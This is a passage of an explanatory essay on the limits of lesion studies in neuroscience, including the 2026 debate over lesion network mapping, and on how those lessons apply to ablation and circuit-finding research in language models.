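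Researchers had hoped to use lesions to find the regions necessary for a task, and recordings of activity to find those sufficient for it. Genon and colleagues explain that degeneracy undermined this plan, because there may be no region that is both necessary and sufficient for a given behaviour.

Because animals can recover from a lesion, the results depend on when they are tested. Liu and Rouiller (1999), in *Mechanisms of Recovery of Dexterity Following Unilateral Lesion of the Sensorimotor Cortex in Adult Monkeys*, destroyed the hand area of the motor cortex on one side in two monkeys. The monkeys lost the skilled use of the opposite hand, then regained part of it over the following months. Temporarily silencing the premotor cortex, a neighbouring region on the damaged side, removed the regained skill. A test straight after the lesion would have suggested that the hand area was indispensable,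 while a test months later would have understated its normal role. Early tests also include the effects of any temporary diaschisis, so neither test would cleanly measure what the missing tissue did.

### From a symptom back to the damage

Suppose that damage at location L reliably causes symptom S. A patient with S may still have no damage at L, because damage elsewhere may also cause S, just as removing any of several resistors could make Gregory's radio howl. Imagine 1,000 stroke patients, of whom 50 have damage at L. If 70% of these 50 have S, and so do 10% of the other 950, then 35 patients have S with damage at L and 95 have S without it. Only 27% of the patients with S have damage at L, although damage there makes S seven times as likely.

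The reverse inference can also fail. In *A New Brain Region for Coordinating Speech Articulation* (1996), Dronkers studied 25 stroke patients who had trouble planning the movements of speech. All 25 had damage in one part of the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, and none of the 19 stroke patients without the speech problem did. In *Re-examining the Brain Regions Crucial for Orchestrating Speech Articulation* (2004), Hillis, Work and colleagues chose patients by their damage instead of their symptoms, comparing 40 who had recent damage to the insula with 40 who didn't. The speech problem was associated with damage or poor blood flow in Broca's area, but not with damage to the insula. Large strokes often damage the insula because of its blood supply, and they also tend to cause lasting speech problems, so the insula can be damaged in nearly every patient with the symptom without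 causing it.

Modern lesion-symptom mapping compares patients with and without damage at each voxel, a small cube of the brain image. But strokes follow blood vessels, so neighbouring regions are often damaged together. Zavaglia and colleagues cite simulations in which this caused substantial errors in methods that test each location separately. *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026) reports that lenient statistical settings are better at finding the true region but also flag many irrelevant voxels, and it advises researchers who use them to limit their causal conclusions.

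### How lesion network mapping works

Patients with the same symptom often have lesions in different places. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 to explain why. The method assumes that the lesions all disrupt one network, so that a symptom is linked to a set of connected regions instead of a single place.

Patients rarely have brain scans from before their injury, so the method uses a connectome, a record of connections in healthy people. "Connection" here means functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two places over time while a person rests in a scanner. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* illustrates the usual steps with 61 lesions:

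1. The researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. In each of 1,000 healthy adults, they correlate activity at the lesion site with activity at every other voxel. They combine the results into one map per lesion and keep the strongest connections.
3. They overlay the 61 maps and count how many lesions connect to each voxel.

Some studies also correlate the connections with the severity of each patient's symptoms. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that researchers have published more than 200 papers using the method and that at least seven clinical trials are under way. Many of the trials' designers hope to use the maps to choose where to stimulate the brain.

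### The critique of January 2026

Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, noticed in December 2024 that the published network for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, trace the resemblance to the arithmetic of the method. Let C be a table in which the entry C(i, r) is the average connectivity between regions i and r in healthy people. Leaving out the optional thresholds, the value of the map at region r is:

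map(r) = Σ over patients of [average of C(i, r) over the regions i in the patient's lesion]

Each lesion selects one or more rows from the same table of connections between brain regions, and the map is the sum of those rows. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the sum approaches the total of all the rows, which shows how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole. The patients' symptoms affect the map only through which rows are selected. Adding rows this way gave almost the same maps as standard software, with an average correlation of 0.96 over 200 lesions.

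A brain with four regions, A, B, D and H, shows the problem. Region H is a hub because its connectivity to each of the other regions is 0.6, while their connectivity to one another is only 0.1. We can ignore each region's connection to itself.

| Lesions | H | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (condition 1) | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B and D (condition 2) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both maps peak at H, although no patient has a lesion there and the two conditions may have nothing in common. A researcher who saw only one of the maps could easily conclude that H was the centre of the network behind the symptom.

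Van den Heuvel and colleagues found signs of this in published work. They re-analysed 102 maps from 72 studies, and some regions, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74% of them. They also took one set of lesions, which had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own movements, and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The new maps typically correlated with the original at 0.84. When they scrambled the connectome so that each region kept its number of connections but was connected to different regions, the maps still correlated with the originals at 0.66 to 0.94 in the four examples they give. This is strong evidence that those maps depended mostly on how connected each region was, and little on what it was connected to.

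Other figures in the critique are less decisive. Nine general patterns of the connectome explained 93% of the variation in the maps whose lesion data were available, but two conditions could still combine those patterns in different proportions, just as different colours on a screen combine the same three primaries. The average correlation between the published maps, ignoring its sign, was 0.40, so the maps could still differ substantially. The amnesia map, for which about half the lesions were in the thalamus, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the overall connectivity of each region. It closely matched the sum of the rows that the lesions had selected, but the formula guarantees that match, and those rows could still be informative.

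A more direct test compared maps of real lesions with maps of random synthetic ones. Of the 78 maps with available lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from the random maps, even by a lenient standard. Luca Cocchi, one of the critics, told The Transmitter that the method was probably not salvageable (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*).

### The reply from the method's users

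Shan Siddiqi, Fox and colleagues responded in February 2026 with a preprint, *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. According to Askham, they re-analysed their own data with neuroimaging statisticians to test whether the findings were specific to a disease or a product of flawed mathematics. Siddiqi reported that the results supported the method, and argued that the critics had misunderstood how researchers use it. He had once shared the worry about using a single connectome, but said he was convinced when the results stayed specific to each condition under strict tests.

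Their main objection is that the critics left out specificity testing, in which researchers compare the map for one condition with maps of lesions that cause other conditions and keep only the regions that differ. In the four-region example, researchers would drop H because it scores 1.2 in both conditions. Fox conceded that his group had never published a clear guide to the whole procedure, so readers could easily miss how important this step was.

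Van den Heuvel and colleagues had discussed specificity tests, arguing that a large pool of lesions from other conditions will approach the total of all the rows, so the test only measures how far a map departs from that total. That seems to be roughly what a specificity test should do, since scattered lesions would produce the total. Their simulations raise a more serious problem. They generated about 500,000 lesions, grouped them into sets, and applied the usual tests. When the lesions in a set overlapped only slightly (a score of 0.16, where 1 means identical lesions), 64% of the sets passed, and 97% passed when the score was above 0.25. Lesions can therefore pass just because they cluster in one part of the brain, whether or not a shared network is involved in the symptom.

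Outside researchers partly agreed with the critique. František Váša told Askham that it raised important concerns but didn't show that the maps contain no information about particular conditions. Janine Bijsterbosch, who had reviewed the critique for the journal, and her colleagues found that maps based on symptom scores also converge for unrelated conditions. She thought the shared pattern might be interesting in itself. Van den Heuvel told Askham that he doubted extra tests could solve the basic problem of drawing every network from one connectome.

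### Null models

A null model shows what a method would produce if the effect of interest were absent. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, built one by moving each lesion to a random place while preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. They repeated this 10,000 times and kept only the voxels where the real lesions' connections overlapped more than the randomly placed ones' did. A hub therefore needs more overlap than a poorly connected region to be kept. In the four-region example, three of the six possible pairs of lesions give H a score of 1.2, so that score would not count as evidence.

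For 40 patients with visual deficits, the map that passed the test against the null model centred on the visual cortex. The amnesia map highlighted the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, and the stuttering map highlighted the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that other studies had linked to stuttering. Nothing passed the test for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from different conditions or for synthetic lesions, although all three had shown high overlap beforehand. So the null model can reject a map that the older procedure would have accepted.

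These results don't settle the dispute. The main article presents maps for six of the ten conditions that Cui and colleagues assembled, and the six don't include addiction or neglect, two of the critics' examples. The null model also moves the lesions all over the brain, so a map can pass the test just because the real lesions cluster. Lesions that impair vision are often in the visual system, so a map that identifies the visual cortex doesn't show that the network adds information beyond the lesions' locations.

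Cui and colleagues also tested the procedure on cases where they knew roughly what to expect. Instead of lesions, they used places that become active during certain tasks, and recovered the known networks for language, movement and social thinking. They then compared working memory for words, faces and locations. The three maps correlated at 0.71 to 0.80, and the correlation fell to zero after the researchers subtracted the part the maps shared, though we would expect that subtraction to cause a fall. The better evidence is that the remainders matched independent maps for "word", "face" and "spatial", although the correlations were only 0.33, 0.19 and 0.13.

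Other researchers have begun to use null models of this kind. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* randomized the locations of tissue loss in each patient with depression but kept the connectome fixed. Because the connectome alone could make whole maps resemble each other, the study doesn't treat that resemblance as evidence of a circuit specific to depression.

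### What a map needs to be compared with

A map of where a symptom comes from is hard to interpret without maps made by the same procedure for other conditions. The insula appeared in many studies, and each could present it as a discovery about one disease. Researchers could only see by comparing the studies that its appearance was little evidence about any particular disease.

The choice of comparison lesions depends on the claim. Random lesions are enough to test whether a set of real lesions has more in common than expected by chance. To claim that a network is specific to one symptom, researchers need lesions that cause a different but related symptom. Cui and colleagues compared patients unaware of their own paralysis with patients unaware of their own blindness. After they subtracted what the groups shared, the remaining maps mainly involved the movement and visual systems. Lesions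 from a random mixture of diseases couldn't have separated unawareness from the disability itself.

Predicting which new patients will have the symptom is a stricter test, because a map that reflects only the connectome shouldn't help. Boes told The Transmitter that his group often finds the maps improve predictions in independent samples. Askham cites a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict deficits after a stroke, so the evidence is mixed.

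A map that passed all these tests would still be based on correlations. Hirabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, point out that the map couldn't show which pathway in the network causes the symptom, or whether a doctor should stimulate or inhibit a target. They propose testing each candidate circuit in animals first, by switching specific cells and connections on or off and recording the animals' behaviour and whole-brain activity.

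## How far the lessons of lesion studies apply to language models

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real version of Gregory's thought experiment about the howling radio in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers had already mapped its transistors and connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and treat it as a brain whose workings they knew.

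They removed each of the 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games.

Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong may still have a general function. Suppose it passes a carry from the eights place to the sixteens place, as 9 + 9 requires in binary. If Donkey Kong is the only game tested that needs this carry while starting up, only Donkey Kong will fail, but any other game that needed it would fail too. Similarly, researchers who ablate attention heads and score the model on three benchmarks could mistake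 a head with a general function for one specific to a single benchmark.

Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. They also proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are already known before trusting the results on brains.

### Transformers that run known programs

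Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. Each step of the program becomes an attention head or an MLP. Tracr places each step after the steps it depends on, then uses rules of thumb to pack steps that can run in parallel into the same layer. A step's exact depth therefore depends partly on this packing.

Two of their examples have two layers each. One calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and the other sorts a list of numbers:

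| Sublayer | Fraction of "x" tokens | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | Nothing | Starts working out each number's rank |
| MLP, layer 1 | Marks each "x" | Finishes working out the rank |
| Attention, layer 2 | Averages the marks | Moves each number to its place |
| MLP, layer 2 | Nothing | Nothing |

The attention sublayer in layer 2 has a different function in each of the two models, and both functions are known with certainty. So the transformer design doesn't tie a function to a depth, and any regular link between function and depth in language models must come from training.

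Compiled models are poor stand-ins for trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to follow known circuits while keeping more realistic weights. During training, they replaced a component's output with its output on another input. The model's answer had to change as the program predicted if the component belonged to the circuit, and stay the same otherwise.

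Mean ablation correctly showed effects only for components in the circuit. Zero ablation also showed effects for components outside the circuit, so a researcher relying on zero ablation would have assigned functions to the wrong parts. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the trained circuits may not be entirely the intended ones.

They also tested automatic methods for finding circuits. A method that patches connections one at a time did clearly better than one that learns which components to switch off. A fast approximation based on gradients did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as patching. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72% to 81% of the errors that three methods made on these models were real connections they missed, rather than false ones they included.

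Some models are trained with a penalty when replacing a circuit component's output fails to change the answer. This discourages backups that would restore the old answer, so these models probably make the problem too easy. A method's success on them is little evidence of how well it handles self-repair.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a problem with how researchers choose between candidate circuits. Researchers usually compare circuits by faithfulness, which is how closely the model's output matches the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Geng, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the more faithful one also gave the intact model's answers more often on new prompts.

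In one of the models with a known circuit, Geng and colleagues altered the circuit at random and compared each altered version with the original. With zero ablation, the altered version scored higher on faithfulness 71.7% of the time, although in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resample ablation, the error rate was 1.1%. The comparison favours resampling somewhat, because they also used resampling to measure the answers on new prompts. Resampling was still unreliable for circuits that four automatic methods found in pretrained language models, where the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs.

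They attribute the wrong rankings to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 sets per pair, the result shows that a suitable set usually exists but doesn't show that restoring signals usually helps.

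### Aphasia symptoms in damaged models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged language models and studied their output much as neurologists study aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage. The five models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix of one layer. The models then answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a scene, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the answers for symptoms from a clinical list. The study covers 112,426 outputs from 2,528 lesions.

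The symptoms varied with depth:

- Missing word endings, missing function words such as "the", and short, simplified sentences peaked in the earliest layers.
- Unclear meaning and invented words were most common after lesions in the first half.
- False starts and words with the wrong sounds (judged from spelling) peaked around 60% of the way through.
- After about 70% of the depth, lesions had almost no effect on any symptom.

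Roll and colleagues suggest that models do their most essential work, including syntax and meaning, as early as possible and use the later layers to refine the output. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that the second half of a model mostly refines the current prediction, but the lesions are weak evidence for what Roll and colleagues suggest.

Late layers may do essential work even though lesions to them cause no symptoms. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. If that meant the layer did nothing essential, the same would be true of every layer tested in that model. Symptoms appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers together, which suggests that the larger model can make up for the loss of one.

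The symptom list describes how the text reads, so a fluent answer with the wrong date could count as symptom-free. The prompts also matter, because late layers can be critical for other tasks. Song and colleagues found this when they removed single heads near the top of Qwen3-8B and tested it on maths problems. Early lesions are also more likely to cause symptoms because their damage can grow in later layers.

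Early and late lesions could produce different symptoms just because the early ones do more damage, so the early peak in syntactic symptoms may not mean that early layers process syntax. Damage to the first few layers may reduce the output to fragments, which lack endings and function words. Severe damage could also hide the symptoms that peak later, because a scorer can recognize a mispronounced word or a false start only if it is clear what the correct text would have been.

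To test this, researchers could compare weak early lesions with strong late ones that cause the same total number of symptoms. Roll and colleagues made a similar comparison of attention and MLP lesions, and the symptoms still differed. MLP lesions led more often to vague or off-topic text, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency. The difference was small, but depth alone would not have predicted it, because each layer contains both sublayers.

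Replacing the damaged weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results. This is a weak check on spoofing because the average weight in a trained matrix is usually close to zero. Roll and colleagues treat the lesions as a stress test rather than a direct measure of what a component normally does.

They also warn against matching parts of a model to brain regions. In a sample scored by human experts, 50 of 306 texts by people fit the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 texts by models did. Damaged models were far more likely than people with aphasia to get stuck repeating themselves, and far less likely to have trouble finding words.

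### Localizers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists often find the brain regions involved in an ability by comparing activity during two closely matched tasks, only one of which needs the ability. Such a pair of tasks is called a functional localizer. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used localizers in 20 language models to find units involved in reasoning about other people's minds. One localizer compares stories about a person with a false belief, such as someone whose keys were moved while he was out, with control stories that involve outdated information but no beliefs, such as an old printed bus schedule.

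They recorded the value of every unit in each layer's output just before the model answered. They then zeroed the units whose values differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total. As a control, they zeroed the same number of the units that differed least.

Across all the models and localizers, zeroing the selected units lowered scores on reasoning about minds and understanding implied meaning slightly more than zeroing the control units did. Scores on general language tests did not clearly fall. But the units may not be specific to social reasoning, since zeroing them did similar harm to the models' ability to keep track of objects in a story.

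The units' location was a poor guide to their importance. The false-belief localizer mostly selected units in middle to late layers, and zeroing them had the predicted effect. A localizer for communicative intent, which involves recognizing irony and deceit, selected units concentrated in the last layers. It usually picked units that also responded to new stories, but zeroing them did no more harm to reasoning about minds or implied meaning than zeroing the control units, a result that Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

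One possible explanation is that the last layers were preparing the answer. In this localizer, the model had to label a remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. If the two kinds of story called for different labels, late units would respond differently to them even if those units did not help infer what the speaker meant. A brain-imaging contrast can mislead in the same way when the two tasks require different responses.

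### Layers and the cortical hierarchy

Researchers can also interpret a layer's depth by matching it to a stage of processing in the brain. Several studies have reported that deeper layers better predict activity in higher-order regions of the cortex, which combine information from many sources. If this match were reliable, what neuroscientists know about a region might suggest what the corresponding layer does.

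Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found no simple match in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. For each layer of the 12-layer model multilingual BERT, they trained a linear model to predict activity in 416 brain regions from the layer's vectors, then tested it on a held-out part of the story.

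Most pairs of layers predicted most regions about equally well. The layer that best predicted a region didn't get steadily deeper from sensory to higher-order areas, and the pattern differed between languages. GPT-2 gave similar results. The larger Mistral's layers differed more, but they didn't follow the cortical hierarchy either.

The layers' vectors did change with depth, so the researchers suggest that the information useful for predicting brain activity carries over from layer to layer. This is plausible, because a late layer's vectors could predict a brain region's activity well using information that the first layer added to the residual stream.

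The study doesn't rule out a hierarchy. The predictions were weak, with an average correlation of at most 0.038 in any large brain network, which makes small differences between layers hard to detect. The models received only one sentence at a time, so their deeper layers couldn't use context from the wider story. The scans were also too slow to capture rapid steps in language processing, and studies with faster recordings have reported a hierarchy. But even a perfect match would show only that a layer and a region contain related information, not that they perform the same computation.

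### A workspace without its own neurons

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison between Claude's middle layers and a workspace in the brain is more specific, because it also relies on interventions. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They accept several parallels: the model can report the contents of its workspace, only a small part of its information enters the workspace, many other parts of the network can read and use that information, and routine processing goes on outside the workspace.

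In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache were less convinced that information enters the model's workspace abruptly, as their theory says it does in the brain, or that the workspace's capacity is as limited as the brain's. The lens found about 25 active concepts at a time, while people can hold perhaps three or four items in working memory. Gurnee and colleagues then ran more tests. The model's representation of ambiguous input stayed ambiguous in early layers but settled on one meaning in later ones, and the 25 concepts formed only about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache see this as evidence of limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

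Claude's workspace still differs from the brain's in two ways. The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops, but a standard transformer has no loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers, and the text the model writes, might partly replace these loops. Global neuronal workspace theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, which are especially common at the front of the brain. Claude's workspace consists of directions spread over the same units that carry everything else. A unit in the middle layers is therefore not necessarily a workspace unit, and it can carry workspace information and other information at the same time.

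The commentary also describes an experiment in which a concept's function depended on its depth in the model. Claude read a passage that hinted at a concept, such as France, without naming it. It then had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues removed the concept's direction from either the early or the late workspace layers. Late removal made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Early removal hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name something else.

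In the avoidance task, late removal made the forbidden answer less likely, while early removal made it more likely. If both removals had just weakened the concept by different amounts, they should have shifted the answer in the same direction. This is good evidence that the model uses the concept differently at the two depths, at least in this task. The researchers could not have found this difference from depth alone; they had to hold the concept constant and compare the two instructions.

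### What exact lesions solve

Researchers can damage any part of a model, while strokes tend to damage neighbouring regions together. This avoids the kind of error that made the insula look essential for speech. Researchers can also run the same model on the same prompt with and without the damage, so they don't have to guess what it could do before, as clinicians do with patients. Neuroscientists can reversibly silence some cells in animals, but they can't restore an entire brain to exactly the same state and repeat the test.

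Repeating an experiment exactly on one model doesn't make the result general. Testing a model on ten thousand prompts is like testing one patient ten thousand times. The results can establish what happens in that model, but another model may arrange its functions differently, as ESM3 seems to.

The wiring of a model is also fully known. Lesion network mapping relies on connection data from healthy people, whereas a researcher can trace the effects of an ablation through the model itself. But every component can take input from every earlier layer, so the wiring diagram rules out little that the order of layers doesn't already rule out. The weights and the input determine which connections matter. Jonas and Kording also had exact lesions and a complete wiring diagram, yet they still found transistors that seemed specific to one game.

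Testing combinations of lesions is much easier in models than in patients, but nobody can test every combination, even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a researcher could test each pair. A strict measure of each head's contribution would require testing every possible set of heads, and there are about 2 × 10⁴³ of them.

A model's weights don't change after an ablation, so a test gives the same result a day or a year later. Any compensation within a forward pass comes from existing components, and researchers can hold those components at their usual outputs to measure how much they compensate.

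Diaschisis has a close counterpart in models, since an ablation changes the inputs of undamaged components. Geng and colleagues found this problem in circuit scores. Exact control over the model doesn't prevent it, but it lets researchers restore selected signals and see which ones mattered.

Degeneracy remains a problem too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports on small sets of neurons that the researchers chose to explain 16 predictions. With 20 neurons per set, 14 of the sets alone reproduced at least 95% of the predicted word's original probability, but removing the set reduced that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, different neurons could evidently support the same word, so the set was sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

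The mistake of identifying a "Donkey Kong transistor" is easier to avoid in a language model. Researchers can write two prompts that differ only in one respect, such as the landmark they name. Comparing these prompts comes closer to isolating a single operation, as Jonas and Kording wanted, than running a whole video game does. But a head that carries information about the landmark's city may do something else on other text, and researchers would not discover that from the landmark prompts.
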